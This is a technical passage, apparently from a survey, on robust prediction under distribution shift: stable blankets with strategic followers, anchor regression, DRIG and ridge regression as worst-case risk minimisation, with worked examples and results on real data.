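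The leader usually knows only the causal graph from before the rule existed, and followers may add arrows to it. The garage might clean cars more thoroughly when it has padded the invoice, which would make Z an effect of X2. The assessor's figure X3 would then be a descendant of a disturbed child, and the stable blanket would shrink from {X1, Z, X3} to {X1}. Kühne and colleagues prove that the stable blanket stays the same as long as the graph has no loops and no new arrow starts from Y, a disturbed child, or a descendant of a disturbed child. They consider these conditions realistic when followers act before seeing the consequences, as when applicants edit a form before submitting it. The conditions are less realistic when followers change one thing, watch the response, and then change another.

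### A worst case over all predictors

Predictors that also use the disturbed children might still have a smaller worst-case risk. They do, for example, if X2 never shifts by more than 1.2, because equal weights on all three covariates then give a risk of at most 0.49. Kühne and colleagues prove that no predictor of any kind has a smaller worst-case risk than the regression on the stable blanket if either of two assumptions holds:

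- **Decoupled counterparts.** For every environment, the set contains another one in which the stable blanket has the same distribution, and in which the disturbed children and their descendants carry no information about Y beyond that in the other covariates.
- **Noise and graph.** For every environment, the set contains another one in which independent noise replaces the equation of each disturbed child and all other equations stay the same. Moreover, every child of Y that descends from a disturbed child is itself a disturbed child.

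The noise-and-graph assumption implies that decoupled counterparts exist. The proof works like the one for arbitrary interventions, with these counterparts in place of the shuffled distributions. If the noise in the example is Gaussian, the counterpart replaces X2 with independent noise. The best predictor from all three covariates is then X1/2 + X3/2, with risk 1/2, so every predictor has a worst-case risk of at least 1/2.

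The interventions don't have to decouple X2 completely. The limit result applied earlier to growing Gaussian shifts also covers the stable blanket. If shifts of X2 are Gaussian with second moment t², the lowest possible risk in the example is (1 + t²)/(3 + 2t²). This is 0.4 at t = 1 and 0.4975 at t = 10, and it approaches 0.5 as t grows.

The theorem of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues could not show that the stable blanket beats the parents, because the set of distributions in that theorem depends on the chosen covariates. For X1 alone, the set includes distributions in which the assessor's figures belong to the wrong cars, which no intervention on X1 or X2 can produce. In the new theorem, the set of environments depends on the causal graph and the permitted interventions but not on the chosen covariates, so the worst-case risks of the two regressions can be validly compared. The risk is 1 for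 the parent regression and 0.5 for the regression on the stable blanket.

Kühne and colleagues consider the noise-and-graph assumption plausible when, for example, Y is a state of health and the disturbed variables it directly causes are sensor readings and questionnaires that patients fill in themselves. For the assumption to hold, patients must be able to make all of these uninformative, and manipulating one must not affect the others. It fails if patients can only change their answers slightly.

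### When a disturbed effect influences an undisturbed one

The condition on the graph rules out an undisturbed child of Y that is also an effect of a disturbed child. Kühne and colleagues show what can happen when a graph violates this condition. Someone sends the result Y of a fair coin toss down one of two telephone lines, and C is the message that arrives. The clean line (D = 0) transmits Y correctly, and the noisy line (D = 1) flips it with probability p < 1/2. An opponent chooses the line, perhaps after seeing Y, but cannot tamper with either line.

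D is a disturbed child of Y, and C is a descendant of D, so the stable blanket is empty. The resulting predictor always gives a probability of 1/2, with risk 1/4. A better rule uses both covariates. It predicts the value of C if the line was clean. If the line was noisy, it predicts 1 − p when C is 1 and p when C is 0. Its risk is p(1 − p) times the probability of the noisy line, so at most p(1 − p) in every environment. For p = 0.1 this bound is 0.09, compared with a risk of 0.25 for the stable blanket predictor.

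The covariates C and D are not an invariant set. If the opponent always sends a 1 down the noisy line and a 0 down the clean one, D alone reveals Y. The rule doesn't use this relationship between D and Y. It relies only on how the lines work, which no intervention can change.

For every graph that violates the condition, Kühne and colleagues construct a linear model with Gaussian noise and a set of environments such that some predictor has a lower risk than the stable blanket in every environment. This holds even though some of the environments replace the disturbed children with pure noise. But every graph also has a model in which the stable blanket is minimax, such as one where Y is an exact function of its parents. So when the condition fails, the graph alone does not determine whether the stable blanket is the best choice.

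*Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) starts from rules like the one for the telephone lines. It divides the covariates into stable ones, whose equations never change, and mutable ones, whose equations may change in any way. For any subset of the stable covariates, the predictor is the mean that Y would have, given that subset, if an intervention had set the mutable covariates to their observed values. In the telephone example, C is stable and D is mutable, and the predictor that uses C is the rule above.

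Liu and colleagues prove that, among predictors of this form, it is best to use all the stable covariates if Y has no undisturbed child that descends from a disturbed child. Kühne and his co-authors use the same condition on the graph, and when it holds the two approaches give the same predictor.

When the condition fails, using all the stable covariates can be worse than using none. The counterexample by Liu and colleagues has the same graph as the telephone lines. The appendix prints two different values for one of its probabilities, but the claim is correct if one takes the values as follows. Let Y be a disease that one person in 1,000 has, C a test result and D whether the testing machine is on. When the machine is on, the result is right 99.9% of the time. When it is off, the result is random. The predictor that uses C gives these probabilities of disease:

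| Machine | Test result | Predicted probability |
|---|---|---|
| on | positive | 0.5 |
| on | negative | 0.000001 |
| off | either | 0.001 |

Now suppose someone who knows who is ill switches the machine off for exactly those people. The test no longer detects any case, but it still gives false alarms for healthy people. The predictor's risk is 0.00125, compared with 0.00100 for a rule that always predicts 0.001. The machine is off only for ill people, so its being off proves illness, but the predictor treats the machine's state as if someone had set it without regard to the patient.

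### Finding the best subset

Choosing among the subsets requires knowing the worst-case risk of each. Liu and colleagues show that this worst case always occurs when each mutable covariate is an exact function of its parents, because a random choice can do no more damage than always choosing the most damaging value. In the machine example, the function is "off if ill, on if healthy". The method trains a neural network to find the most damaging functions for each subset, then picks the subset with the smallest worst-case risk.

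An older method, the surgery estimator that Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria proposed in 2019, selects the subset by its error on held-out training data. In an example from Kühne and colleagues, the subset it selects has a risk of 0.25 in training but 0.75 in the worst environment, while the stable blanket has a risk of 0.67 in both.

With d stable covariates there are 2^d subsets, but many lead to the same predictor because the extra covariates add no information once the others are known. Liu and colleagues search only one subset from each group that shares a predictor. In their medical application, this reduced about 33.6 million subsets to 25,307 and the estimated computing time from 6.4 years to 42 hours.

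That application predicts a score for everyday functioning in Alzheimer's disease from brain volumes, demographic data and a genetic marker. The 757 patients were divided into seven age groups, four for training and three for testing, and this was repeated three times. Two simulations each used 10 training and 10 test environments. The table gives the largest mean squared error over the test environments.

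| Method | Simulation, condition holds | Simulation, condition fails | Alzheimer's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on all covariates | 1.34 | 1.86 | 1.40 |
| Invariant causal prediction | 1.86 | 2.33 | 1.18 |
| Surgery estimator | 0.93 | 1.10 | 1.07 |
| Liu and colleagues | 0.93 | 1.08 | 0.89 |

Invariant causal prediction, the method of Peters and colleagues that searches for Y's parents, did worse than ordinary regression in both simulations. It often finds only some of the parents, so this is not a clean test of the parent regression, but it shows that caution about which covariates to use can increase error more than the shifts do. On the Alzheimer's data, invariant causal prediction did better than ordinary regression. The new method's advantage there is less certain than it appears, because the smallest age group had only 27 patients and each of the two lowest errors varied by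 about 0.1 between repetitions.

### Simulated opponents and a light tunnel

Kühne and colleagues tested the stable blanket against opponents that respond to the predictor. They used two simulated models, a linear one and the nonlinear one described earlier. The follower was a neural network that learned, within a fixed limit on its shifts, either to maximise the leader's error or to minimise the average prediction.

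In the linear model, the errors of the parent regression and the stable-blanket regression did not change with the limit, and the stable blanket's was lower. The predictor that used all covariates did well when the limit was small, but its error rose sharply as the limit grew. The predictors ranked the same way in the nonlinear model, but the errors of the parent and stable-blanket regressions also rose slightly. Most of the stable blanket's rise was the change in true risk already described, while all of the parents' rise came from estimation, because the follower moved the covariates to places where the fitted function was inaccurate. More training data made the errors steadier.

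They also used a light tunnel, a physical device that Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann built for testing causal methods. A computer sets the red, green and blue levels of a lamp, and sensors measure infrared and visible light at three positions along the tunnel. The outcome Y was a yes-or-no variable computed from the first infrared sensor. The leader predicted Y from the lamp settings and the sensors at the second and third positions. The follower wanted a low average prediction and could change only the two sensors at the third position, by choosing from 49 candidate environments. The experimenters varied how many of these were available, starting with the ones closest to a reference environment.

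The published information about the device suggests a graph in which the lamp settings cause Y and all the sensor readings, and nothing else connects the sensors. The stable blanket would then be the lamp settings alone. But this graph implies that two sensors at different positions are independent given the lamp settings, and statistical tests rejected that independence in most training environments. The sensors are probably dependent because a hidden common cause, perhaps background light, affects Y and all the sensors. If the graph includes this cause, the stable blanket also contains the two sensors at the second position because they carry information about the hidden cause, even though they are neither causes nor effects of Y.

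The predictor that used only the lamp settings had a higher error in the reference environment than the predictors that added the second-position sensors. The predictor that used all the covariates was the only one whose average prediction the follower could shift much, and it had the highest error when many environments were available. Once at least about five environments were available, the predictor that used the lamp settings and the second-position sensors had the lowest error. A method that used no graph found the same set from three training environments by keeping only sets that passed an invariance test and predicted well. These results agree with the hidden-cause explanation but do not prove it, because the researchers proposed the new graph after the tests had rejected the old one.

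### Hidden causes and the stable blanket

The analysis of the light tunnel relies on *Stable Blanket with Hidden Variables and Cycles* (Hanqing Xiang, 2026) for graphs with hidden causes. The construction again removes covariates through which an intervention could disturb the relation to Y, then takes the Markov blanket of what remains. With hidden causes, there may be several ways to do this or none. There is no way to do it in the mileage example, where an intervention shifts a parent of Y that shares a hidden cause with Y.

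Kühne and colleagues give an example with two ways. Y is pure noise, and there are three covariates:

- A = kY + noise
- B = noise + v
- C = B + noise

All the noise terms are Gaussian with variance 1. One hidden cause makes the noise in A and B correlate at 1/2, and another does the same for Y and the noise in C. Both {A} and {B, C} are invariant sets, but their union is not, because when the two sets are combined, B helps to estimate the noise in A, and how much it helps depends on knowing v.

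| Predictor | Risk, k = 2 | Risk, k = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| B and C | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| A and the difference C − B | 0.19 | 0.63 |

Which of the two invariant sets is better depends on k, which the graph does not show. The predictor in the last row has a lower risk than either for every positive k. It uses all three covariates, although no invariant set contains all three. Its risk is still the same for every shift, because it uses B and C only through their difference, in which v cancels.

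## When shifts are bounded

If shifts of X2 can be arbitrarily large, the predictor with the smallest worst-case risk must give X2 zero weight, but few real disturbances are unlimited. A garage can pad its invoices by 20%, perhaps by 50%, but the insurer would stop paying if the garage billed ten times the true cost. When the size of the shifts has a known limit, a predictor with a small positive weight on X2 has a smaller worst-case risk than the causal predictor.

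### The best weight for a given bound

Let v be independent of the noise, as before, and let its second moment E[v²] be at most t². With weight 1 − b on X1 and b on X2, the risk at the limit is (1 − b)² + b²(1 + t²). Smaller shifts give a smaller risk, so this is the worst case. Its derivative with respect to b is zero when 1 − b = b(1 + t²), and therefore

$$b=\frac{1}{2+t^2},\qquad \text{worst-case risk}=\frac{1+t^2}{2+t^2}=1-\frac{1}{2+t^2}$$

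The causal predictor X1 has risk 1, so for every finite t the predictor with the best weight has a lower worst-case risk, by 1/(2 + t²). The table also includes the least-squares predictor fitted to the undisturbed data, X1/2 + X2/2, whose worst-case risk is (2 + t²)/4.

| Bound t | Best weight on X2 | Its worst-case risk | Worst-case risk of X1/2 + X2/2 | Risk of X1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
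| 1 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.091 | 0.909 | 2.75 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.990 | 25.5 | 1 |
| no limit | 0 | 1 | infinite | 1 |

In the worst case, least squares does worse than the causal predictor once t exceeds 1.4, which is less than the standard deviation of X2 in the undisturbed data (1.7). The best weight's advantage over the causal predictor also shrinks quickly, from a third at t = 1 to 9% at t = 3. Someone who expects shifts of several standard deviations therefore gains little in the worst case by using X2. They gain more if no shift occurs, because the predictor with weight 0.091 has risk 0.83 on undisturbed data.

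If the noise is Gaussian and v may vary at random from case to case, no rule, linear or not, has a smaller worst-case risk. The set of allowed shifts then includes Gaussian shifts with second moment t², and by the averaging argument, every rule has a risk of at least (1 + t²)/(2 + t²) under them. If v must instead lie between −t and t, a nonlinear rule can do somewhat better, because a shift confined to an interval cannot be Gaussian.

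### Anchor regression

Using this result requires knowing which variables shift and how far. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2019), in *Anchor regression*, estimate both from anchor variables. An anchor is an observed variable from outside the system that affects the variables in it, such as a site, a period or a laboratory batch. The method needs anchors only in the training data, because the finished predictor uses only X.

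For a linear predictor with weights b, take the error Y − Xᵀb and split it into two parts. The first, written P_A(Y − Xᵀb), is the best linear prediction of the error from the anchors A, and the second is everything else. Anchor regression chooses the b that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\big((\mathrm{Id}-P_A)(Y-X^{\top}b)\big)^2\big]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\big(P_A(Y-X^{\top}b)\big)^2\big]$$

where Id leaves its argument unchanged, all variables have mean zero and γ ≥ 0 is a penalty. If the anchor is a site label, the left term is the variance of the errors within sites and the right term is the variance of the sites' average errors. A large γ therefore penalises predictors that are systematically too high at some sites and too low at others.

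Suppose that an anchor A with mean 0 and variance 1 shifts X2 in the training data of the three-variable example, so that X2 = Y + n + A. With weights 1 − b and b, the error is (1 − b)e − bn − bA. The anchor predicts only the last term, so the objective is

(1 − b)² + b² + γb²,

and the best weight on X2 is 1/(2 + γ). This is the bounded-shift solution with t² = γ. At γ = 0 the weight is 1/2, as if nobody had ever disturbed X2. At γ = 1 the two terms add up to the ordinary squared error, and the weight is the one that least squares finds on the disturbed training data, 1/3. As γ grows, the weight goes to 0.

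The same path exists in general. At γ = 0, anchor regression removes the effect of the anchors from all variables before regressing (partialling out). At γ = 1 it is least squares, and as γ goes to infinity it approaches the two-stage least squares solution. In the mileage example with fuel vouchers as the anchor, the slope is (3 + γ)/(2 + γ). It falls from 1.5 at γ = 0 to 1.33 at γ = 1 and 1.14 at γ = 5, and approaches the causal value of 1 as γ goes to infinity.

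Rothenhäusler and colleagues take the same model, make the hidden cause affect Y twice as strongly, and shift X by 1.8 in the new data. Their equations give a risk of 6.24 for partialling out, 4.66 for least squares and 5 for the causal slope. An intermediate predictor with γ = 5 has a risk of 4.29, lower than all three standard methods.

To compute the estimate with ordinary software, one multiplies the anchor-predicted part of every variable by √γ, leaves the rest unchanged and runs least squares on the result. When the anchors are site labels, this exaggerates the differences between sites by moving each site's averages √γ times as far from the overall average. The usual confidence intervals are not valid for the transformed data. Algebraically, the estimator is a K-class estimator.

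### Why the penalty equals a worst case

The objective contains only quantities from the training data. Theorem 1 of Rothenhäusler and colleagues shows that, for every b, the objective equals the largest risk over a set of shifts, and the training data need not contain most of these shifts.

Collect the covariates, Y and any hidden variables H in one vector Z. In training, the model is Z = BZ + ε + MA. The matrix B holds the causal coefficients, M holds the effects of the anchors, and the noise ε has mean 0 and is independent of A. In a new environment, a shift v replaces MA, so that Z = BZ + ε + v. The theorem states that

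$$\mathbb{E}\big[\big((\mathrm{Id}-P_A)(Y-X^{\top}b)\big)^2\big]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\big(P_A(Y-X^{\top}b)\big)^2\big]=\sup_{v\in C^{\gamma}}\mathbb{E}_v\big[(Y-X^{\top}b)^2\big]$$

with the shift set

$$C^{\gamma}=\big\{v:\ vv^{\top}\preceq\gamma\,M\,\mathbb{E}[AA^{\top}]\,M^{\top}\big\}$$

The symbol ⪯ means that the right side minus the left has no negative eigenvalue, so for every direction u, (u·v)² is at most γ times the mean of (u·MA)². No shift in the set is therefore larger, in any direction, than √γ times the root-mean-square effect of the anchors in that direction during training.

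The proof has four steps:

1. Solving the model gives Z = (I − B)⁻¹(ε + v), provided that the inverse exists. Since X and Y are entries of Z, the error Y − Xᵀb is a weighted sum w·(ε + v). The weights w depend on B and b but not on v.
2. The noise has mean 0 and is independent of v, so the risk is E[(w·ε)²] + (w·v)².
3. By the definition of the set, (w·v)² is at most γE[(w·MA)²]. With Σ for the matrix γM E[AAᵀ]Mᵀ, the shift v = Σw/√(wᵀΣw) belongs to the set and reaches this limit. (If wᵀΣw is 0, the limit is 0 and every shift in the set reaches it.)
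4. In training, the error is w·ε + w·MA. The anchors predict all of the second part and nothing of the first. The left term of the objective is therefore E[(w·ε)²], and the right term is γE[(w·MA)²].

The minimiser of the objective is thus minimax among linear predictors. The theorem also holds for random shifts, with E[vvᵀ] in place of vvᵀ. For γ = 1, it shows that least squares on pooled data from several sites is already minimax over shifts up to the size that occurred in training. In the mileage model with the stronger hidden cause, γ = 5 is optimal for shifts of X up to √5, or about 2.24.

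Step 1 of the proof relies on linearity, because only then is the extra risk exactly proportional to the square of the shift. The proof also guarantees protection only in directions in which the anchors moved the system during training, a limitation discussed in a later section.

With fewer anchors than covariates, the limit as γ grows need not be the causal predictor. If we add the independent assessor's figure X3 to the example and let the anchor act only on X2, the weights on X1, X2 and X3 are proportional to 1, 1/(1 + γ) and 1. The predictor therefore approaches X1/2 + X3/2, the regression on the stable blanket. So one anchor can be enough to find this predictor without a causal graph, as long as the anchor moves every variable that will later shift.

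### Anchors that act on the outcome or on hidden causes

Unlike an instrument, an anchor may affect Y other than through X, because step 1 of the proof treats all entries of Z the same way. If the anchors moved Y or a hidden variable in training, the set contains shifts of that variable.

Suppose the anchor in the three-variable example acts on Y, so that Y = X1 + e + A and X2 = Y + n. The objective is (1 − b)²(1 + γ) + b², and the best weight on X2 is (1 + γ)/(2 + γ). This weight rises to 1 as γ grows, so the predictor approaches X2, which is minimax for unlimited shifts of Y. The same method with the same settings moves towards the cause or the effect depending on where the anchor acts, and the user doesn't have to know where that is.

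The weights in anchor regression no longer estimate causal effects. In the mileage example, an anchor that acts on how rushed drivers are (H) gives the slope (3 + 2γ)/(2 + γ), which approaches 2 as γ grows, although the causal slope is 1. This difference helps prediction if H is what changes. When Rothenhäusler and colleagues simulated shifts of a hidden cause, the causal slope did worse at every shift size than partialling out, least squares and anchor regression with γ = 5.

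When one anchor acts on Y and a separate one acts on X2, no weight protects against large shifts of both, as shown in an earlier section. One can detect this in the training data, because no choice of b makes the errors uncorrelated with both anchors.

The result is different when a single anchor A shifts both Y and X2. Let Y = X1 + e + A and X2 = Y + n + A, as when a general price rise makes repairs more expensive and the garage adds a surcharge of the same size. The weights on X1 and X2 are both 1/2 for every γ. The error is (e − n)/2, which does not contain A, so the risk stays at 0.5 however large the shift.

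Rothenhäusler and colleagues call weights anchor-stable if they are the same for every γ, and prove that this holds whenever the weights at the two ends of the path are equal. If some weights make the errors uncorrelated with the anchors, anchor-stable weights have the same risk under every shift in the directions of the anchors. Under further assumptions, they also equal the causal effects of the covariates. Two of these assumptions are that at least one anchor acts on each covariate and that the effects of the anchors on the error do not cancel exactly. The price-rise example violates both, because no anchor acts on X1 and the two effects of A on the error cancel. Without these assumptions, anchor-stable weights may include a nonzero weight on an effect of Y, as they do for X2 here.

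### The cost of a wrong bound

A predictor tuned to a bound t0 puts weight 1/(2 + t0²) on X2. If the shift turns out to have size t, its risk is

$$\frac{(1+t_0^2)^2+1+t^2}{(2+t_0^2)^2}$$

The tuned predictor's risk exceeds 1, the risk of the causal predictor, once t² is larger than 2 + 2t0². The limits on t are 1.4 for t0 = 0, 2 for t0 = 1, 4.5 for t0 = 3 and 14.2 for t0 = 10. The shift can therefore always exceed the bound by 40% without making the tuned predictor worse than the causal one.

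The table shows the risk when the bound is wrong. Its second-to-last row is for a nonlinear rule designed for Gaussian noise. The rule adds half of X2 − X1 to X1, but limits this correction to between −0.5 and 0.5.

| Predictor | No shift | Shift of 1 | Shift of 3 | Shift of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tuned to t0 = 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 2.75 | 25.50 |
| tuned to t0 = 1 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 1.56 | 11.67 |
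| tuned to t0 = 3 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 1.66 |
| tuned to t0 = 10 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| capped correction | 0.64 | 0.76 | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| X1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Overestimating the bound adds at most 0.5 to the risk, the difference between the causal predictor and the best predictor on undisturbed data, but underestimating it can increase a linear predictor's risk without limit. The capped rule's risk rises towards 1.25 as the shift grows but never exceeds it, because a very large shift of X2 can only push the correction to its cap. Someone with no idea of the bound might prefer this rule to every linear one in the table, although its worst-case risk is 25% higher than that of X1.

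Christiansen and colleagues state the general result as their Proposition 3.4. If a predictor is minimax over one set of interventions on the covariates, its worst-case risk over any subset is at most that of the causal function. Over a set not contained in the first, its worst-case risk can be higher than the causal function's, even in linear models. The bound for subsets holds because the predictor's worst-case risk over a subset is at most its worst-case risk over the full set, which is at most the causal function's risk, and that risk is the same in both sets. Christiansen and colleagues conclude that one can improve on the causal function only with reason to believe that the true set of interventions is not much larger than the specified one.

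Proposition 3.3 of Christiansen and colleagues is the limit derived earlier, that the squared distance from the causal function is at most four times the noise variance, or 4 in the example. For shifts within its bound, a tuned predictor is much closer, with a squared distance from X1 of at most 1/(2 + t0²), which never exceeds 0.5. But the proposition covers only the set of shifts over which the predictor does as well as the causal function. A shift of 10 is outside that set for the predictor tuned to t0 = 1, and increases its squared distance to 11.3.

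### Shifts in the variance of the noise

Anchor regression learns about shifts only from differences in averages. Suppose half the training cases come from the undisturbed environment and half from one where X2 receives a random shift with mean 0 and variance 1, drawn separately for each case. If the anchor is the environment label, the average error is 0 in both environments for every b, so the penalty is always 0. The method then returns the least-squares weight on X2, 0.4, for every γ.

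Shen and colleagues propose a method that also uses differences in variance. They call it DRIG, for distributional robustness via invariant gradients. If R_e(b) is the risk in environment e, DRIG minimises

$$\min_{e}R_e(b)+\gamma\sum_{e}\omega_e\Big(R_e(b)-\min_{e'}R_{e'}(b)\Big)$$

where the weights ω_e add up to 1. The penalty is the average amount by which the other environments are harder to predict than the easiest one. At γ = 0 this is least squares on the easiest environment, and at γ = 1 it is least squares on the pooled data. In the example, the objective is (1 − b)² + b² + γb²/2, so the weight on X2 is 1/(2 + γ/2) and goes to 0 as γ grows. For shifts with second moment 5, γ = 10 is the right choice. It gives the weight 1/7 and a risk of 0.86, compared with 1.32 for the weight 0.4.

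The guarantee has the same form as Theorem 1. Let S_e be the matrix of second moments of all the noise terms in environment e, including the noise of Y and the influence of hidden causes. DRIG requires a reference environment, numbered 0, whose second moments are the smallest in every direction. It then minimises the worst-case risk over all environments whose noise has a second-moment matrix of at most

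$$S_0+\gamma\sum_{e}\omega_e\,(S_e-S_0)$$

DRIG and anchor regression have the same objective when the environments differ only by constant shifts and the reference environment has none. Otherwise DRIG covers at least as many disturbances as anchor regression. With two environments there are only two vectors of averages, so anchor regression can extend its protection in at most two directions. DRIG can extend it in all directions if the second environment disturbs every variable. DRIG also allows disturbances that multiply the noise by a factor instead of adding to it.

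As γ grows, DRIG increasingly favors weights at which the average gradient of the risk over the environments equals the gradient in the reference environment. With two environments, Berarducci and colleagues' estimator approaches the solution of the same equation, which need not be causal if Y shifts too. The robustness guarantee holds even then.

### Noisy anchors and nonlinear predictors

Sometimes nobody records the anchor itself. A garage's financial difficulties might drive its overbilling, for example, while the insurer sees only how often the garage pays its suppliers late. Let the insurer use W = A + w in place of A, where w is independent noise with variance s². In the example, W predicts only a share 1/(1 + s²) of the variance that A adds to the error. The weight on X2 becomes 1/(2 + γ′), with

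γ′ = 1 + (γ − 1)/(1 + s²).

If s² = 1 and γ = 9, then γ′ = 5, so an insurer who wants protection against shifts of up to 3 is protected only up to 2.2. A larger γ would compensate, but the insurer can't determine s² from W alone. A second proxy with independent noise solves this problem. Each proxy's covariance with the error is −b, and the covariance between the proxies is the variance of A. Multiplying the two covariances with the error and dividing by the covariance between the proxies gives b², the part of the error's variance that A itself would predict.

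For nonlinear predictors, Rothenhäusler and colleagues replace Xᵀb in the objective with a function g(X) and minimise over a class of functions. The solutions again range from partialling out, through least squares, to instrumental variables. But the error is no longer linear in the shift, so the linear proof fails at its first step and the shift set has no simple description. They conjecture that the method behaves much like the linear one, but the two can differ substantially. For a linear predictor, the extra risk at a shift of 10 is 100 times the extra risk at a shift of 1, while for the capped rule above it is about five times as large.

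### Tests on real data

Rothenhäusler and colleagues tested anchor regression on 17,379 hourly counts of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., from 2011 and 2012. They predicted the square root of the count from temperature, perceived temperature, humidity and wind speed, after removing the effects of weekdays and holidays. The anchor was the date, with one level per day. They divided the two years into five consecutive blocks, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and recorded the average squared error for each day.

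Larger values of γ reduced the errors on the worst days and slightly increased them on the best days, as the theory predicts. For the 90% quantile of the daily errors (the level that the worst tenth of days exceed), the best γ was about 2, and the error was 10% lower than for least squares. For the 5% quantile, the best γ was about 0.35. Each γ was chosen on the same held-out days that were used to measure the improvement, so the 10% figure is optimistic. The best γ for the 90% quantile is also close to least squares and far from the instrumental-variable end of the path.

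In their other test, they checked whether findings replicate. From a database of gene expression in human tissue, they took the 13 tissues with more than 300 samples each, and regressed each of 200 randomly chosen genes on the other 12,947. The anchors were technical and genetic covariates such as sex, genotyping platform and estimated hidden factors. They ranked the genes in each regression by the smallest absolute value of their coefficient between γ = 0 and γ = 1, and counted how many of the top 20 or fewer also ranked at the top in another tissue. This ranking replicated better than that of the lasso, a standard method for regressions with many covariates. The result is evidence about variable selection, not worst-case error. Prediction between tissues was poor. On average, the share of variance that a lasso explained was 37% within a tissue and slightly negative in a different one.

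Shen and colleagues tested DRIG on single cells with one gene disturbed at a time. They used the 10 most strongly expressed genes, one as the outcome and nine as covariates. The training data had 11,485 undisturbed cells and 10 environments of 100 to 500 cells, each with a disturbance of one of the 10 genes, including the outcome. In the test environments, the disturbed gene was outside the 10, so the disturbance affected them through a hidden variable. From hundreds of such environments, they kept the 50 in which least squares fitted to undisturbed cells did worst.

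The largest error over the 50 environments fell as γ increased and changed little beyond γ = 5. DRIG's largest error was smaller than anchor regression's, which suggests that the disturbances changed variances as well as averages. Both did better than group DRO, which minimises the largest risk over the training environments and so does not protect against larger shifts. The 50 environments include only cases where least squares failed, so comparisons with least squares favour the other methods. The comparison between DRIG and anchor regression is less affected.

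In a second test, they predicted the average heart rate of intensive-care patients between 48 and 72 hours after admission from 31 covariates. They trained on 784 patients in four regions of the United States and tested on 67 patients from a Boston hospital that was not in the training data. DRIG had a lower error than least squares fitted to the pooled data, but anchor regression and group DRO did not. None of the regions provided the reference environment that the basic theorem requires. With only one new hospital, the test measures performance under one shift, which may be far from the worst.

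### Choosing the bound

The theorems take γ as given, and both groups leave the choice to the user. When there are no data from the new environment, Shen and colleagues rely on expert knowledge. Rothenhäusler and colleagues recommend cross-validation that leaves out whole levels of the anchor, such as entire days or sites. The user fits the predictor on the remaining days or sites for several values of γ, then keeps the γ that gives the smallest value of a chosen quantile, such as 90%, of the errors on those left out. Under Gaussian assumptions, a formula links the quantile directly to γ, but they advise against relying on it for other data. They also advise against simply letting γ go to infinity.

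Cross-validation assumes that future sites will differ from the training sites about as much as those differ from one another. Even if they do, the size of the differences is hard to estimate from a few sites. In Bühlmann's example of data from ten countries, suppose that each country's shift is drawn from the same Gaussian distribution and can be measured exactly. A 95% confidence interval for the variance of the shifts would still run from about half to 3.3 times the estimate. The tuned predictor does worse than the causal predictor once the error in t² exceeds a factor slightly above 2, so the upper end of the interval can lie outside the range where it does at least as well.

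One can also start from the largest shift T that seems credible and require that the predictor do no worse than the causal one for any shift up to T. In the example this means 2 + 2t0² = T², so t0² = T²/2 − 1. For T = 3, the weight on X2 is 2/11, twice the minimax weight for that bound. This predictor's risk is exactly 1 at a shift of 3 and 0.70 without a shift, compared with 0.91 and 0.83 for the minimax predictor. This choice suits someone who expects large shifts to be rare but wants a guarantee against them.

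Covariates from the new environment are often available before any outcomes. DRIG-A, a variant by Shen and colleagues, uses them to choose γ and the weights ω_e so that the second moments of the covariates match those in the new data. In the example, the variance of X2 − X1 is 2 + t², so a variance of 11 in the new data would indicate t = 3 and a weight of 1/11. This inference depends on the training environments, because the method attributes the extra variance to a shift of X2 if only X2 shifted in training. But an equally large shift of Y also raises the variance to 11, and the weight 1/11 then has a risk of 8.3, against 0.91 for the best weight.

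A few outcomes from the new environment can settle the question, because they show whether the error of X1 has grown. Shen and colleagues use such outcomes in DRIG-A when they are available. Another variant, DRIG-A+, replaces the single γ with a matrix of settings. It fits this matrix mostly to the covariates and uses the outcomes to set only one number. They prove that if the new environment supplies covariates for many cases but outcomes for few, DRIG-A+ has lower expected error there than least squares on the new data alone, provided that the product of covariates and outcome varies enough from case to case. In the single-cell data, both variants needed relatively few outcomes to beat all the methods that used only the training data. The advantage of DRIG-A+ over least squares on the new data shrank as the number of outcomes grew.

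## Causal prediction as a case of distributionally robust optimisation

Anchor regression is an instance of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which minimises the worst-case risk over an uncertainty set. In anchor regression, the training data and the parameter γ determine the set of shifts. *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro, 2026) traces DRO back to work by Scarf and others in 1957. Most uncertainty sets in DRO are defined by a distance from the training distribution rather than by interventions. The causal predictor minimises the worst-case risk over some sets but is a poor choice for others.

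### How the set decides the predictor

Rothenhäusler and colleagues point out that several standard methods solve this problem for different sets. If the set contains only the training distribution, the solution is least squares. If it contains all interventions on the covariates, the solution is the causal function. If it is a set of measurement errors, the solution is ridge regression, which adds a multiple of the squared weights to the squared error and so shrinks the weights towards 0.

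Suppose that in new data each covariate X_k comes with an error ξ_k that has mean 0 and is independent of everything else. A linear predictor with weights b then has the error (Y − Xᵀb) − ξᵀb. The two parts are uncorrelated, so its risk is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[(Y-X^{\top}b)^2\big]+\sum_k \mathbb{E}[\xi_k^2]\,b_k^2$$

If each E[ξ_k²] can be anything up to γ, the worst case is when they all equal γ, and minimising the risk in that case is ridge regression with penalty γ.

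In the three-variable example, the ridge weights are (1 + γ)/(2 + 4γ + γ²) on X1 and (1 + 2γ)/(2 + 4γ + γ²) on X2. At γ = 1 they are 0.29 and 0.43, so X2, the effect of Y, has more weight than X1, its cause. This is because X2 has variance 3 and X1 has variance 1, so an error of the same size distorts X1 more.

If only X2 is measured with error, the penalty is γb², and the best weight on X2 is 1/(2 + γ), the same as for a bounded shift of X2. Measurement error in X2 and a shift of X2 have the same effect here because X2 affects no other variable. They differ for X1, because a shift of X1 also moves Y and a measurement error does not.

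Anchor regression minimises the worst-case risk over a set of shifts that grows with γ, so for γ above 1 it lies between least squares and, if the anchors are valid instruments, the causal function.

### Reweighting the training cases

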